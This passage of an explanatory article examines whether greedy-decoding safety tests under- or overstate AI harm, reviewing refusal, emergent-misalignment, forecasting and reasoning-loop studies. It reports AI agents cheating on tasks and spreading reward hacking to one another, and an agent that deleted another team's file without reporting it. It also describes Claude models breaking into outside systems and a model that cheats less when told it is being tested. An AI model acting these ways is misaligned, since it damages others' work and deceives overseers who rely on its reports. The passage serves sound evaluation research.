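Which error is larger depends partly on how often a model's greedy replies are harmful. In an invented example, two models receive the same 1,000 harmful requests and differ only in how many of their greedy replies are harmful. For both models, 4% of sampled replies are harmful when the greedy reply is safe, and 30% are safe when the greedy reply is harmful.

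| | Mostly safe model | Often harmful model |
|---|---|---|
| Requests with a harmful greedy reply | 50 | 500 |
| Added by sampling (4% of the safe ones) | +38 | +20 |
| Removed by sampling (30% of the harmful ones) | −15 | −150 |
| Harm rate, greedy | 5% | 50% |
| Harm rate, sampled | 7.3% | 37% |

The greedy test makes the first model look safer than it is and the second look less safe. If every greedy reply is safe, the measured rate of harmful replies is zero, so it can only match or understate the rate under sampling.

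Several of the experiments sample responses only to requests that a model refused under greedy decoding, so the measured harm can only go up. These experiments show how much harm a greedy test misses, but not whether the test understates harm overall.

### A thousand replies per request

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, sampled more heavily than anyone else discussed here. They tested three small models, Phi-1.5, Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B, on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. For each request they drew 1,024 replies of 128 tokens with top-p sampling at 0.9. A classifier gave each reply a toxicity score, an estimate of the probability that the reply was harmful. In all three models, the average score of the sampled replies was higher than the greedy score.

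The number of samples makes the evidence for that comparison look stronger than it is. The averages that Scholten and colleagues plot come from a single request per model. For the full set of 100 requests, they instead plot an upper confidence bound on each request's harm rate. This bound is never zero, and would be about 0.4% even if all 1,024 replies were harmless. A large bound is still good evidence of harm that the greedy reply missed. But the paper doesn't report the average gap over all 100 requests, so we can't say how far off a greedy score would have been.

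Their other experiments concern unlearning, which means training a model to forget something, such as private or copyrighted text. One model was a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Under greedy decoding, it seemed to have forgotten. But when Scholten and colleagues sampled its answers and searched them for the right keywords, they found that for 38% of the questions the upper bound on the chance of a leak was above 10%. With 1,024 samples, a bound that high requires about 80 answers containing the keyword, so it reflects actual leaks as well as statistical caution. This is the clearest case of a greedy test giving false reassurance, although the greedy score indicated complete success, so any error could only have been an understatement of leakage.

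The results were different when they trained Phi-1.5 to forget facts about invented authors and scored each answer by how much of its wording overlapped with the correct answer. For two of the forgetting methods, the average score of the samples matched the greedy score, but some samples revealed much more than others, which the greedy score didn't show. On one question, they also found pairs of methods with identical greedy scores but very different distributions of sampled scores.

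### How many refusals survive sampling

In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer models with up to 27 billion weights on 2,650 requests, about half of which a model should refuse. For each request they collected one greedy reply and ten sampled replies at each of three temperatures (1, 1.5 and 2). Three other models judged the replies by majority vote. For the requests that a model had refused under greedy decoding, the researchers counted how many of its sampled replies were also refusals.

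At temperature 1, between 94% and nearly 100% of the sampled replies from the Llama and Qwen models were still refusals, depending on the model and the test set. At temperature 2, which is far higher than most chatbots use, the refusal rate averaged 91.9% across all seven models. The lowest rate was 84.0%, for Qwen3.8-27B on one of the test sets.

The failure rate is higher if we count requests where any of the ten samples failed to refuse. At temperature 1, this happened for 3% of the refused requests with Llama 3.1 8B and for 17% with Qwen2.5 7B. At temperature 2, the range was 15% to 38%.

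Howard and colleagues started from greedy refusals, so these figures count only cases where sampling turned a refusal into a non-refusal. They don't report how often sampling turned a harmful greedy reply into a refusal. Some of the refused requests were also harmless, because one of the test sets, XSTest, includes innocent questions that sound dangerous. For those questions, a reply that doesn't refuse is an improvement.

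They did measure harm directly for requests that a model had answered harmlessly under greedy decoding. Even at temperature 2, only 0.7% to 1.4% of the sampled replies to those requests were harmful, so the greedy reply was a good guide for them.

In Howard and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5 refused 91 of the harmful JailbreakBench requests under greedy decoding, and 87 of those refusals began "I'm sorry, but I". As explained earlier, when refusals share an opening like this, greedy decoding can refuse even if most sampled replies would comply. Their figures suggest that this is rare in the models they tested, because otherwise the models would have refused far fewer of the same requests under sampling.

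### Verdicts that change from run to run

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests, including requests the models did not refuse under greedy decoding. Each model answered each request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled each reply as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Larsen counted a request as flipping if its replies did not all get the same label.

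| Model | Flips at temperature 0 | At 0.3 | At 0.7 | At 1 | All 20 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

The average rate of flips within a single temperature rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1. But the models complied least often at temperature 1, in 3.0% of replies. By this measure, a greedy test would have made them look more harmful than a test at temperature 1. Larsen suspects that compliance was lowest there partly because some of the sampled text was too incoherent to help anyone.

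Many of the flips were between a refusal and partial help, so they are less alarming than they sound. When Larsen counted partial help as refusal, the average flip rate over all 20 replies fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Stability also varied by topic. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies had the same label. By that standard, 89% of the requests involving copyright were unstable, but none of the 15 about self-harm were.

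Larsen's agreement figure of 98.7% for Llama 3.1 8B doesn't show that greedy replies predict what the model does when it samples. He compares a single greedy reply with a "ground truth", which is the most common label among five greedy runs of the same request, including the run he is checking. We would expect greedy runs to agree with each other. He also reports that one reply agrees with the majority of all 20 replies 92.5% of the time, but that reply can come from any of the four temperatures, so this figure isn't specific to greedy decoding.

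Larsen concludes that one reply per request is enough at greedy decoding. That is reasonable if the chatbot will also run at greedy decoding. For a chatbot that samples, we would need to compare each greedy label with the labels at the chatbot's temperature. Larsen has published the data, so others could do this.

### Why flips can rise while average harm stays the same

Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, found a similar pattern on a larger scale. They tested nine models at six temperatures from 0 to 1 and three levels of numerical precision, because companies often compress models by lowering their precision to make them cheaper to run. Six judge models assessed about 322,000 replies. At temperature 1, the flip rate reached 53.0% in the worst case, even where the average rate of harmful replies changed only modestly.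 Compression usually made little difference to safety.

Half the verdicts can change while the average barely moves, because opposite errors can cancel, as shown earlier. Suppose a model replies harmfully 30% of the time to half of the requests and 70% of the time to the other half, and its greedy reply to each request matches its more frequent behaviour. The harm rate is then 50% under both greedy decoding and sampling. But if we sample five replies per request, about 83% of the requests will get both safe and harmful replies.

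Flip rates also depend on how many replies the researchers draw, so they are hard to compare between studies. If 5% of the replies to a request are harmful, a flip will appear 23% of the time in five replies and 64% of the time in twenty. A high flip rate is good evidence that single replies are unreliable, but it doesn't show whether greedy scores are too high or too low.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compares the average harmfulness of models' replies at temperature 0, which is greedy decoding, and at 0.7. The researchers fine-tuned models from two families, five times for each setup. Average harmfulness was always higher at 0.7 for the models based on Llama, but temperature had no discernible effect for those based on Mistral. So a tester can't correct greedy scores by adding the same amount for every model.

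Small test sets make it harder to establish a difference between greedy and sampled scores. Common safety sets contain only 100 to 500 harmful requests, according to Beyer and colleagues. They calculate that if a model gives harmful replies to 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its harm rate on similar requests is 42% to 58%. For 5 harmful replies to 100 requests, the same method gives about 2% to 11%. A gap of two or three percentage points may therefore be real for the requests in the test but not hold for others.

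### Judge errors and incoherent text

In all these studies a program classifies replies as harmful or not, and its mistakes can be as large as the effect of temperature. Larsen had two judge models label the same 35,005 replies from two of his models. Llama 3.1 70B labelled 5.6% of them as compliance, and Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled 8.3%, about 50% more. When he kept only the replies on which both judges agreed, the flip rate fell from 26.8% to 17.5%.

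A judge can even disagree with itself. For 154 requests, Qwen 2.5 7B produced exactly the same text in all five greedy runs. Claude 3.5 Haiku still gave mixed labels for nine of them, probably in part because the judge was itself sampling at temperature 1. (The text differed between greedy runs for most of the other requests, which Larsen attributes to tiny rounding differences in the hardware's arithmetic.)

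If a judge makes the same share of mistakes on greedy and sampled replies, the mistakes don't bias a comparison of averages much, but they inflate any measure based on finding at least one harmful reply. A judge that mistakes 1% of refusals for compliance will wrongly flag at least one of ten refusals 9.6% of the time. That is as large as some of the any-of-ten figures from Howard and colleagues.

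They did check their judges against three people on 50 replies. The judges agreed with the majority of the people on 45 and labelled the other five as refusals when most of the people did not. The people agreed with the judges on all 25 replies that the judges labelled as non-refusals. That is reassuring, but 25 replies are too few to rule out an error rate of 1%.

High temperatures can also produce gibberish. A scorer that checks for refusal phrases will find none in a string of random words and count it as compliance, while one that checks for harmful content will count it as safe. Incoherent text can therefore make sampling look either more or less dangerous than greedy decoding, depending on the scorer.

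When Howard and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B with its default settings, their detector flagged 70.5% of the replies as degenerate at temperature 1.5 and 99.97% at temperature 2. They switched to a stricter way of discarding unlikely tokens for that model, and scored incoherent text separately for all seven models. So when sampling replaced a refusal, the new reply was sometimes nonsense rather than harmful help.

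### Do stronger models hide more risk?

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, make a much stronger claim than the other papers. They argue that greedy tests systematically understate risk, and that the problem gets worse as models become more capable. Their main evidence compares the share of requests with a harmful greedy reply to the share with at least one harmful reply in eight samples. They divide the difference between these shares by the second share to get an "illusion index", which they interpret as the fraction of the risk that a greedy test can't see. Four of their seven models show the pattern:

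| Model | Harmful greedy reply | At least one harmful in 8 samples | Difference | Illusion index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60% | 75% | 15 points | 0.20 |
| Mistral 7B | 30% | 55% | 25 points | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6% | 32% | 26 points | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 3% | 28% | 25 points | 0.89 |

The main problem is that this compares one attempt with eight, and eight attempts will usually turn up more harm than one even if greedy decoding has no bias. For Llama 3.1 8B, 32% of the requests had at least one harmful reply among eight samples. The share of all sampled replies that were harmful could therefore be anywhere from 4%, if each of those requests had exactly one harmful reply, to 32%, if all eight were harmful. The greedy score of 6% falls within that range, so we can't tell from the published figures whether it was too low or too high. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill, the lowest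 possible rate is 3.5%, just above the greedy score of 3%.

The comparison with eight samples is fair if the worry is that someone will regenerate the reply until a harmful one appears. But then the natural conclusion is that eight attempts are riskier than one, which would also be true if the single attempt were a random sample.

The calculation can't produce a negative result either. Joshi and colleagues assume that whenever the greedy reply is harmful, at least one of the eight samples is too, so the sampled figure is always at least as high as the greedy one. A request with a harmful greedy reply and eight safe samples would count against their claim, but their assumption excludes such cases.

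The trend with capability is also weaker than the index suggests. From Mistral 7B to DeepSeek-R1-Distill, the index rises from 0.45 to 0.89, but the difference between the two shares stays at about 25 points. The index rises because the greedy score falls. The stronger models in this table have no more hidden risk than Mistral 7B in absolute terms, but hidden risk makes up more of their total because they have less visible risk.

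It is unclear how far the numbers in the table are measurements of real replies. Its caption begins the main finding with "In our simulations", and the caption to a similar table about reasoning refers to "simulated values". The paper also defines the greedy reply as the most probable complete reply (the mode), which greedy decoding does not necessarily produce.

A greedy test can still miss harm on individual requests. But showing that it systematically understates harm across a whole test would also require an estimate of how much it overstates harm on other requests, which Joshi and colleagues don't provide.

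### Frontier models

None of these comparisons includes the closed models that the leading companies sell. Larsen's largest model has 12 billion weights, and Howard and colleagues' largest has 27 billion. Howard and colleagues also switched off step-by-step reasoning in five of their seven models, so their results don't cover the way many people use such models.

We also can't safely extrapolate from one model size to another. Among the three Gemma 4 models tested, the share of refused requests that got at least one non-refusal in ten samples at temperature 1 was 10.5% for the smallest, 16.9% for the middle one and 6.8% for the largest. In the Qwen family, the share was higher for the newer 27-billion-parameter model than for the 9-billion one (14.2% against 10.9%).

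If a model with very thorough safety training refuses nearly every request in a test under greedy decoding, there are almost no harmful replies for sampling to replace with harmless ones. Any substantial error in its greedy score must then be an understatement of harmful behaviour, but we can't tell from a greedy score near zero how large that error is.

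## How much does behaviour matter if it appears in only a few outputs?

If we describe models by what they do most of the time, one that gives harmful answers in a third of its replies looks the same as one that gives them once in a million. Users would notice the first model's problem within a few conversations, but the second model's failures show up only when a great many people use it. Some would say that we can learn nothing about the model from such rare replies.

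### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on only insecure computer code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that it suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and argued for wiping out humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment and have since produced it in many other models, for example by training them on bad medical advice.

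Models with emergent misalignment misbehave in only some of their replies. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained three copies of a small chat model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports recommendations. They then drew eight replies from each copy to each of 168 prompts on other topics, at temperature 1. The medical copy gave misaligned replies 26.8% of the time, the financial copy 34.5% and the sports copy 27.3%.

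Training on insecure code can have a much weaker effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that models from three such training runs, each measured at two points, gave misaligned replies between 1.8% and 5.3% of the time. The model without this training gave none.

An average rate doesn't determine the result of a majority summary. The medical version's average rate was 26.8%, but its majority summary could be anything from zero, if the rate were the same on every prompt, to almost 54%, if every misaligned reply came from prompts with rates just above one half.

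Some evidence suggests that individual prompts get a mix of aligned and misaligned replies. Haseeb and Tahir also built a set of 69 prompts, each with one aligned and one misaligned reply that the medical version had written. Each of the three versions then wrote 16 new replies to each of nine of those prompts, and 38.9%, 50.7% and 41.7% of their replies were misaligned. These rates are higher than the earlier ones partly because Haseeb and Tahir chose prompts that had already produced a misaligned reply.

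At least one study, *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), used greedy decoding. The team gave emergently misaligned models 822 prompts from real chatbot users, chosen because a model could plausibly answer them in a harmful way. They took one reply to each prompt, and a judge model scored how evil it was from 0 to 100. They also measured how close each prompt was to the harmful training data, using the model's internal activity before that training. Prompts closer to the training data tended to get more evil replies. The average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that the two rankings were exact opposites.

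Greedy decoding can reveal emergent misalignment, especially on prompts that resemble the training data, but it doesn't measure how often the misalignment appears under sampling. Domingues and colleagues drew ten replies per prompt at temperature 1, which allows an estimate of that rate. Comparing both methods on the same models and prompts would show how much a majority summary leaves out.

The lowest rates need some caution. In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) scored the same replies with different judge models and slightly different cut-offs, and the share that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also trained a model on a harmless but odd collection of unpopular tastes, and 5.88% of its coherent replies then counted as misaligned. The 2% to 5% from insecure code is therefore no higher than the rate that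 harmless training produced in another model. The rates of 27% to 35% are much harder to explain this way.

Even a reliable rate of misaligned replies doesn't show what those replies contain. Domingues and colleagues tested eight kinds of behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery, in models trained on 13 datasets. Models with nearly the same overall rate could differ greatly in which kinds had increased.

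### How often agents cheat

The same problem affects tests of current commercial models. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent told to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

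| Model | Runs with cheating | Expected in 10,000 similar runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 80 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 410 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 800 |

"Usually does not cheat" describes all three models, even though the cheating rates of the first and last differ tenfold. It also describes an openly available model that cheated 44.1% of the time. Of the 20 models that Gray Swan tested, Faisal reports only two that cheated more than half the time, Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%).

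Reporting only whether a model ever tried to cheat also groups very different models together. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, ran cybersecurity tests on several leading models and found that every one of them tried to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates over 475 runs per model, including 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

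Gray Swan's figures are averages over 25 scenarios, so they can hide large differences between scenarios. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would have a cheating rate of 4%, but a customer whose work resembled that one scenario would see it cheat constantly.

Real averages can come from rates this uneven. peralice (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 on a different set of tasks and described the results as tentative in the blog post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. The model cheated in roughly 10% of runs overall, but the rate was close to zero in almost every environment, and only two had a substantial number of cheating runs.

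The samples in each scenario are also small. Faisal writes that Gray Swan repeats each variant of a scenario five times. A model that cheats 10% of the time would not cheat in any of five runs 59% of the time (0.9⁵). For Claude Opus 5.5, which had the same average as Fable 5.2, the confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The order of models with similar scores is therefore uncertain, but a tenfold gap is less likely to be due to chance.

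### One in a million

A behaviour can be far rarer than this and still be almost certain to occur. Suppose each reply has a probability p of showing the behaviour, independently of the others. The chance that none of n replies shows it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at one in a million, this gives:

| Number of replies | Chance of at least one | Expected number |
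|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1 million | 63% | 1 |
| 10 million | 99.995% | 10 |

A safety test with 1,000 replies would almost certainly miss a behaviour that appears once in a million replies, but a service that answered ten million requests would almost certainly produce it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that language models process billions of queries a day. At one billion, the behaviour would appear about 1,000 times a day.

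If requests arrive at random, the formula depends only on the average rate, so the result is the same whether every request has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply or one request in a million always gets a harmful reply. The distinction matters only under greedy decoding, for the reason given earlier.

The formula also assumes that one failure doesn't make another more likely, which can be wrong when agents work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models. In networks of 256 agents that could see their neighbours' work, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On another task, 94% of agents cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted, even though they rarely cheated alone. A rare act by one agent can therefore spread to most of the group. The formula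 could still give the chance of a first cheat, but p × n would underestimate the total number of cheats.

### Forecasting failures that a test hasn't seen

Developers can't run ten million test queries for every behaviour that worries them. Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, therefore looked for a way to predict rare failures from a small test in which none had occurred. Their method has four steps:

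1. Find the behaviour rate of each test query. This can mean sampling many replies and counting. If the behaviour is a particular answer to a multiple-choice question, the model's probability for that answer gives the rate directly.
2. Rank the queries by their rates and keep the ten highest, because most of the risk often comes from a few queries.
3. Convert each of those rates, p, into a score, −log(−log p). Then fit a straight line that relates the score to the logarithm of S, the share of queries that score at least as high: log S = a × score + b.
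4. Set S to 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected after release. Read the score off the line and convert it back into a rate. This is the forecast for the worst query among n.

The straight line is an assumption from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. In this theory, the highest values from many different distributions follow one of a few common patterns. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel pattern and then checked whether it fitted.

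The line means that the logarithm of the highest rate shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In an invented example, one query in 100 has a rate of at least 10⁻³ (0.1%) and one in 1,000 has a rate of at least 10⁻² (1%). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 3 to 2. Shrinking it by another third gives 10⁻¹·³³, or about 5%, for the worst query in 10,000. Another third gives about 13% for the worst in 100,000. The line therefore predicts that 100,000 user queries will include one that triggers the behaviour about once in every eight attempts, even though no query in the test had a rate much above 1%.

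Jones and colleagues tried the method on power-seeking, self-preservation and attempts by a model to copy itself elsewhere. They wrote 100,000 system prompts, standing instructions that each gave the model a personality and a job, such as health assistant or sales adviser. They combined these with questions that described a situation and offered two actions, one of them misaligned. In one kind of question, the model had to say whether to make changes that would temporarily shut it down. The behaviour rate was the probability that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, would choose the misaligned action.

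The forecasts used 100 to 1,000 system prompts to predict the highest rate among 10,000 to 90,000 others, by fitting a line to the ten highest scores. They were off by 0.05 on average, so a true rate of 0.40 might be forecast as 0.35 or 0.45. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was off by 0.12. When no prompt in the test had a rate above 0.5, the average error rose to 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method.

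They also forecast what share of system prompts would push the rate above one half, which is where the misaligned action becomes the greedy choice when there are only two options. They used only tests in which no prompt had reached that point. The typical forecast was off by a factor of about 11, compared with more than 12,000 for the simpler method. An error of 11 is large, but a greedy test of the same prompts would have found no misaligned choices, leaving nothing to extrapolate from. Even a company that runs its model with greedy decoding would therefore benefit from knowing the output probabilities, because they help predict how often its greedy replies will go wrong on new prompts.

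Jones and colleagues also studied misuse, using requests for dangerous information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest rate among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Over all the test sizes, the average error was a factor of about 50. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance, and this happened 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

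The method assumes that users' queries come from the same source as the test queries. People who adapt their requests to get around a model's defences, or customers who find new uses for the model, would break that assumption. A forecast based on the ten highest rates also depends heavily on which queries happen to be in the test. Jones and colleagues add that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it does in open-ended situations. They didn't test forecasts for millions or billions of queries, because checking them would have been too expensive.

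### Noise or character?

A sceptic can object that one harmful reply in a million is no evidence of a model's character, because any model will eventually produce any text if we sample from it without cutting off unlikely tokens. On this view, the harmful reply is an accident of sampling, and the other 999,999 replies show what the model is like.

One response is that rare harmful outputs matter regardless of what they show about the model's character. A company that answers ten million such requests has sent out about ten harmful replies, and they do the same damage whether or not they were accidents. A high failure rate is reason enough to act, as when an airline replaces a type of bolt that fails too often. For the most serious risks, as Jones and colleagues note, a single failure can be catastrophic.

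This is a good reason to care about rare replies even if the sceptic is right about what they reveal. But whether the sceptic is right affects the choice of remedy. If harmful replies come only from unlikely tokens that the sampler happens to pick, top-p sampling should remove most of them with little downside. If they come from a tendency that certain prompts bring out, top-p sampling would fail on those prompts, because the harmful tokens would no longer be unlikely there.

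The other response is that noise from the sampler wouldn't follow a pattern. If the rate of a behaviour rises and falls with the subject of the prompt, the setting or the model's training, the behaviour must depend on something in the model. There is plenty of evidence that rates do vary in this way:

- In Li and colleagues' experiment, the link between evil replies and closeness to the training data almost disappeared in models without the harmful training (a correlation of −0.07 instead of −0.73).
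- *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that misaligned models gave bad answers more often to questions about safety and harm than to questions about the model's persona and worldview.
- The AI Security Institute concluded that the techniques used to train a model have a substantial effect on cheating, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.
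- In one of peralice's environments, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line hardly changed the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 (57% to 53%).

The last result is the most worrying for testers, because a low average can hide a high rate in particular circumstances. If a shop assistant stole only once a year, but always when the cameras were off, we wouldn't call it a slip. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common ways of correcting emergent misalignment can leave it in place, so that the model seems corrected until a particular context triggers the behaviour.

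All of these rates are far above one in a million, so they don't show that much rarer behaviour is systematic too, but a real case suggests that it can be. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, which makes the rate about one in 120 million. But most of those transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to do anything similar. Anthropic had earlier searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three of the four incidents, or about one in 47,000.

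All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it to the real internet. The behaviour looks extremely rare across all transcripts largely because the circumstances were rare.

Even a systematic pattern does not prove that a model has a bad character. Li and colleagues reject the idea that emergent misalignment gives a model an evil persona. When they prompted models to play such a persona, the evil replies were no longer linked to closeness to the training data. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, as its title indicates, takes the opposite view. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) urges caution about both the behaviour and its apparent cures. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost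 at once, but the effect depended largely on differences in the length of the training replies.

The evidence supports the more modest claim that these models are disposed to misbehave in certain circumstances. This claim fits accounts of dispositions based on the proportion of cases in which a thing responds, and it doesn't require the models to have a hidden personality.

A single flagged reply might be an accident, or it might not be harmful at all. If an automatic judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, a test with a million replies will produce about 1,000 false alarms for every real one-in-a-million failure, so someone has to read the flagged replies. If one of them is harmful, the tester can send the same prompt a few hundred more times. If 5% of the new replies are also harmful, the first one wasn't an accident, and the tester has found a prompt on which the model behaves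 far worse than it does on average.

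## Can reasoning models and agents be tested at greedy decoding at all?

Most of the refusal experiments used chat models that answer immediately. A reasoning model first writes out its working in a chain of thought, which can run to tens of thousands of tokens, and an agent may take dozens of actions to finish a task. Greedy decoding works poorly for such long outputs because some models get stuck and never finish, and a run that does finish may be one that users would rarely see. Outside testers can no longer use greedy decoding at all on some of the strongest models.

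### Loops in contest mathematics

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave nine open reasoning models problems from a mathematics contest for American high-school students. They collected 20 responses to each problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, and cut off any response that reached 30,000 tokens. They counted a response as looping if some string of 30 tokens appeared in it at least 20 times. They also tried a looser rule, 10 tokens repeated 10 times, but nearly all the extra responses it caught were false alarms, such as responses that repeated a formula for good reason.

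| Model | Looping responses under greedy decoding |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 54% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |
| OpenThinker3 1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3 7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |

Looping fell as the temperature rose and largely disappeared at the higher settings. Within each family, smaller models looped more than larger ones. The two OpenThinker3 models learned to reason from text that QwQ-32B, their teacher, had written. If the smaller student had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly, it would loop in about 4% of responses, not 30%. Pipis and colleagues therefore think that errors in learning are a main cause of loops.

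Harder problems usually caused more loops. The smaller OpenThinker3 model looped on 51% of its attempts at the hardest problems and 13% at the easiest. The exception was the Phi-4 models, which looped more on problems they could solve because they often reached the answer and then got stuck repeating an introduction to it.

Ordinary chat models are less prone to looping. The chat version of Phi-4 hardly looped, even though the reasoning models built from it looped in over 40% of responses. Llama 3.1 8B and one small Qwen chat model did loop, but less than the corresponding reasoning models. The difference may come from the training data, since examples of reasoning contain a lot of backtracking and restating.

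Pipis and colleagues write that most companies that release reasoning models recommend a temperature high enough to avoid loops, and give DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B as examples. A greedy test of such a model therefore uses a setting its makers advise against.

### How an easy step beats the right one

Pipis and colleagues describe two ways learning errors can produce loops. One occurs when the right next step is hard to identify and an easy, repetitive step is always available.

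Suppose that at some point in a proof, the teacher takes the right next step with probability 0.8 and restates a known fact with probability 0.2. Greedy decoding would work well for the teacher. But suppose the student can't tell which of five possible steps is the right one. The best it can do in training is to spread the 0.8 evenly over all five:

- restating the fact: 0.2
- each of the five steps: 0.8 ÷ 5 = 0.16

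Greedy decoding now restates the fact. If the student then has the same choice with the same probabilities, it will keep restating the fact until it reaches the token limit. Under sampling, the chance of restating the fact ten times in a row is about 1 in 10 million (0.2¹⁰).

The student moves on 80% of the time, but greedy decoding loops because that 80% is split evenly among five indistinguishable next steps. Each has a 16% chance, which is less than the 20% chance of repeating. With n such steps, greedy decoding loops when the probability of repeating is above 1 ÷ (n + 1), the same threshold at which a rare refusal becomes the greedy reply. If there are 20 such steps, a 5% chance of repeating is enough.

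To test the idea, Pipis and colleagues trained a small network to walk through a diagram in which five paths lead out from a central point and only one reaches the goal. At each point, the training walks moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. The right path was hard to learn, and a network that spreads the 0.7 evenly over five paths gives each one 0.14, less than the 0.3 for jumping back. Under greedy decoding, the network kept returning to the start and reached the goal only 5% of the time, compared with 20% for picking a path at random.

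Sampling only partly fixed the problem, because raising the temperature gets a model out of a loop without teaching it the right step. When the training walks included some wrong turns, so that the network could learn to try other paths, it reached the goal in 72% of attempts at temperature 1. But it took 67 steps on average, while a perfect learner would have needed about 25.

One of the real transcripts fits this explanation. The smaller OpenThinker3 model, the student, had to pair up 12 letters into two-letter words and work out a probability. It kept restating that the letters of each word are in alphabetical order. Pipis and colleagues cut the transcript just before the final loop and had the student and its teacher each continue it five times under greedy decoding. The student looped every time and the teacher never did. They then sampled 50 continuations from each model at temperature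 0.7, and GPT-5 judged that one of the student's and 34 of the teacher's contained a useful insight. The loop therefore reflects a real weakness in the student, but greedy decoding also removed the small chance of progress it had under sampling.

### Returning to the same mistake

Loops can also form when no step is hard to learn. In another version of the experiment, the training walks chose among the five paths at random and started again after a wrong one. A perfect learner would give each path a probability of 0.2. The trained network's probabilities were slightly off, and the errors persisted, so a path that was slightly more probable than the others on one visit to the centre was usually still the most probable on the next. Greedy decoding therefore tried the same path repeatedly and reached the goal in only 44% of attempts. Pipis and colleagues found a success rate of about 99% at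 every temperature above zero that they tried.

In this case the greedy result badly misrepresents the model, whose probabilities were nearly right. A real transcript shows a similar pattern. While counting eight-digit numbers divisible by 22, the smaller OpenThinker3 model made a mistake, ran into a contradiction, started again and made the same mistake several more times.

Once a loop begins, it tends to strengthen, as Holtzman and colleagues had already found with GPT-2. A network can learn this from very few looping examples. When one training walk in 1,000 was an endless loop, the network's probability of jumping back to the start climbed towards 1 as a loop went on.

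The diagrams are far simpler than real reasoning, and Pipis and colleagues don't claim to have found every cause of loops. Their largest model has 32 billion weights. Larger models in a family looped less, so the strongest current models may rarely loop on problems like these, though harder problems might still make them loop.

### What a loop does to a safety score

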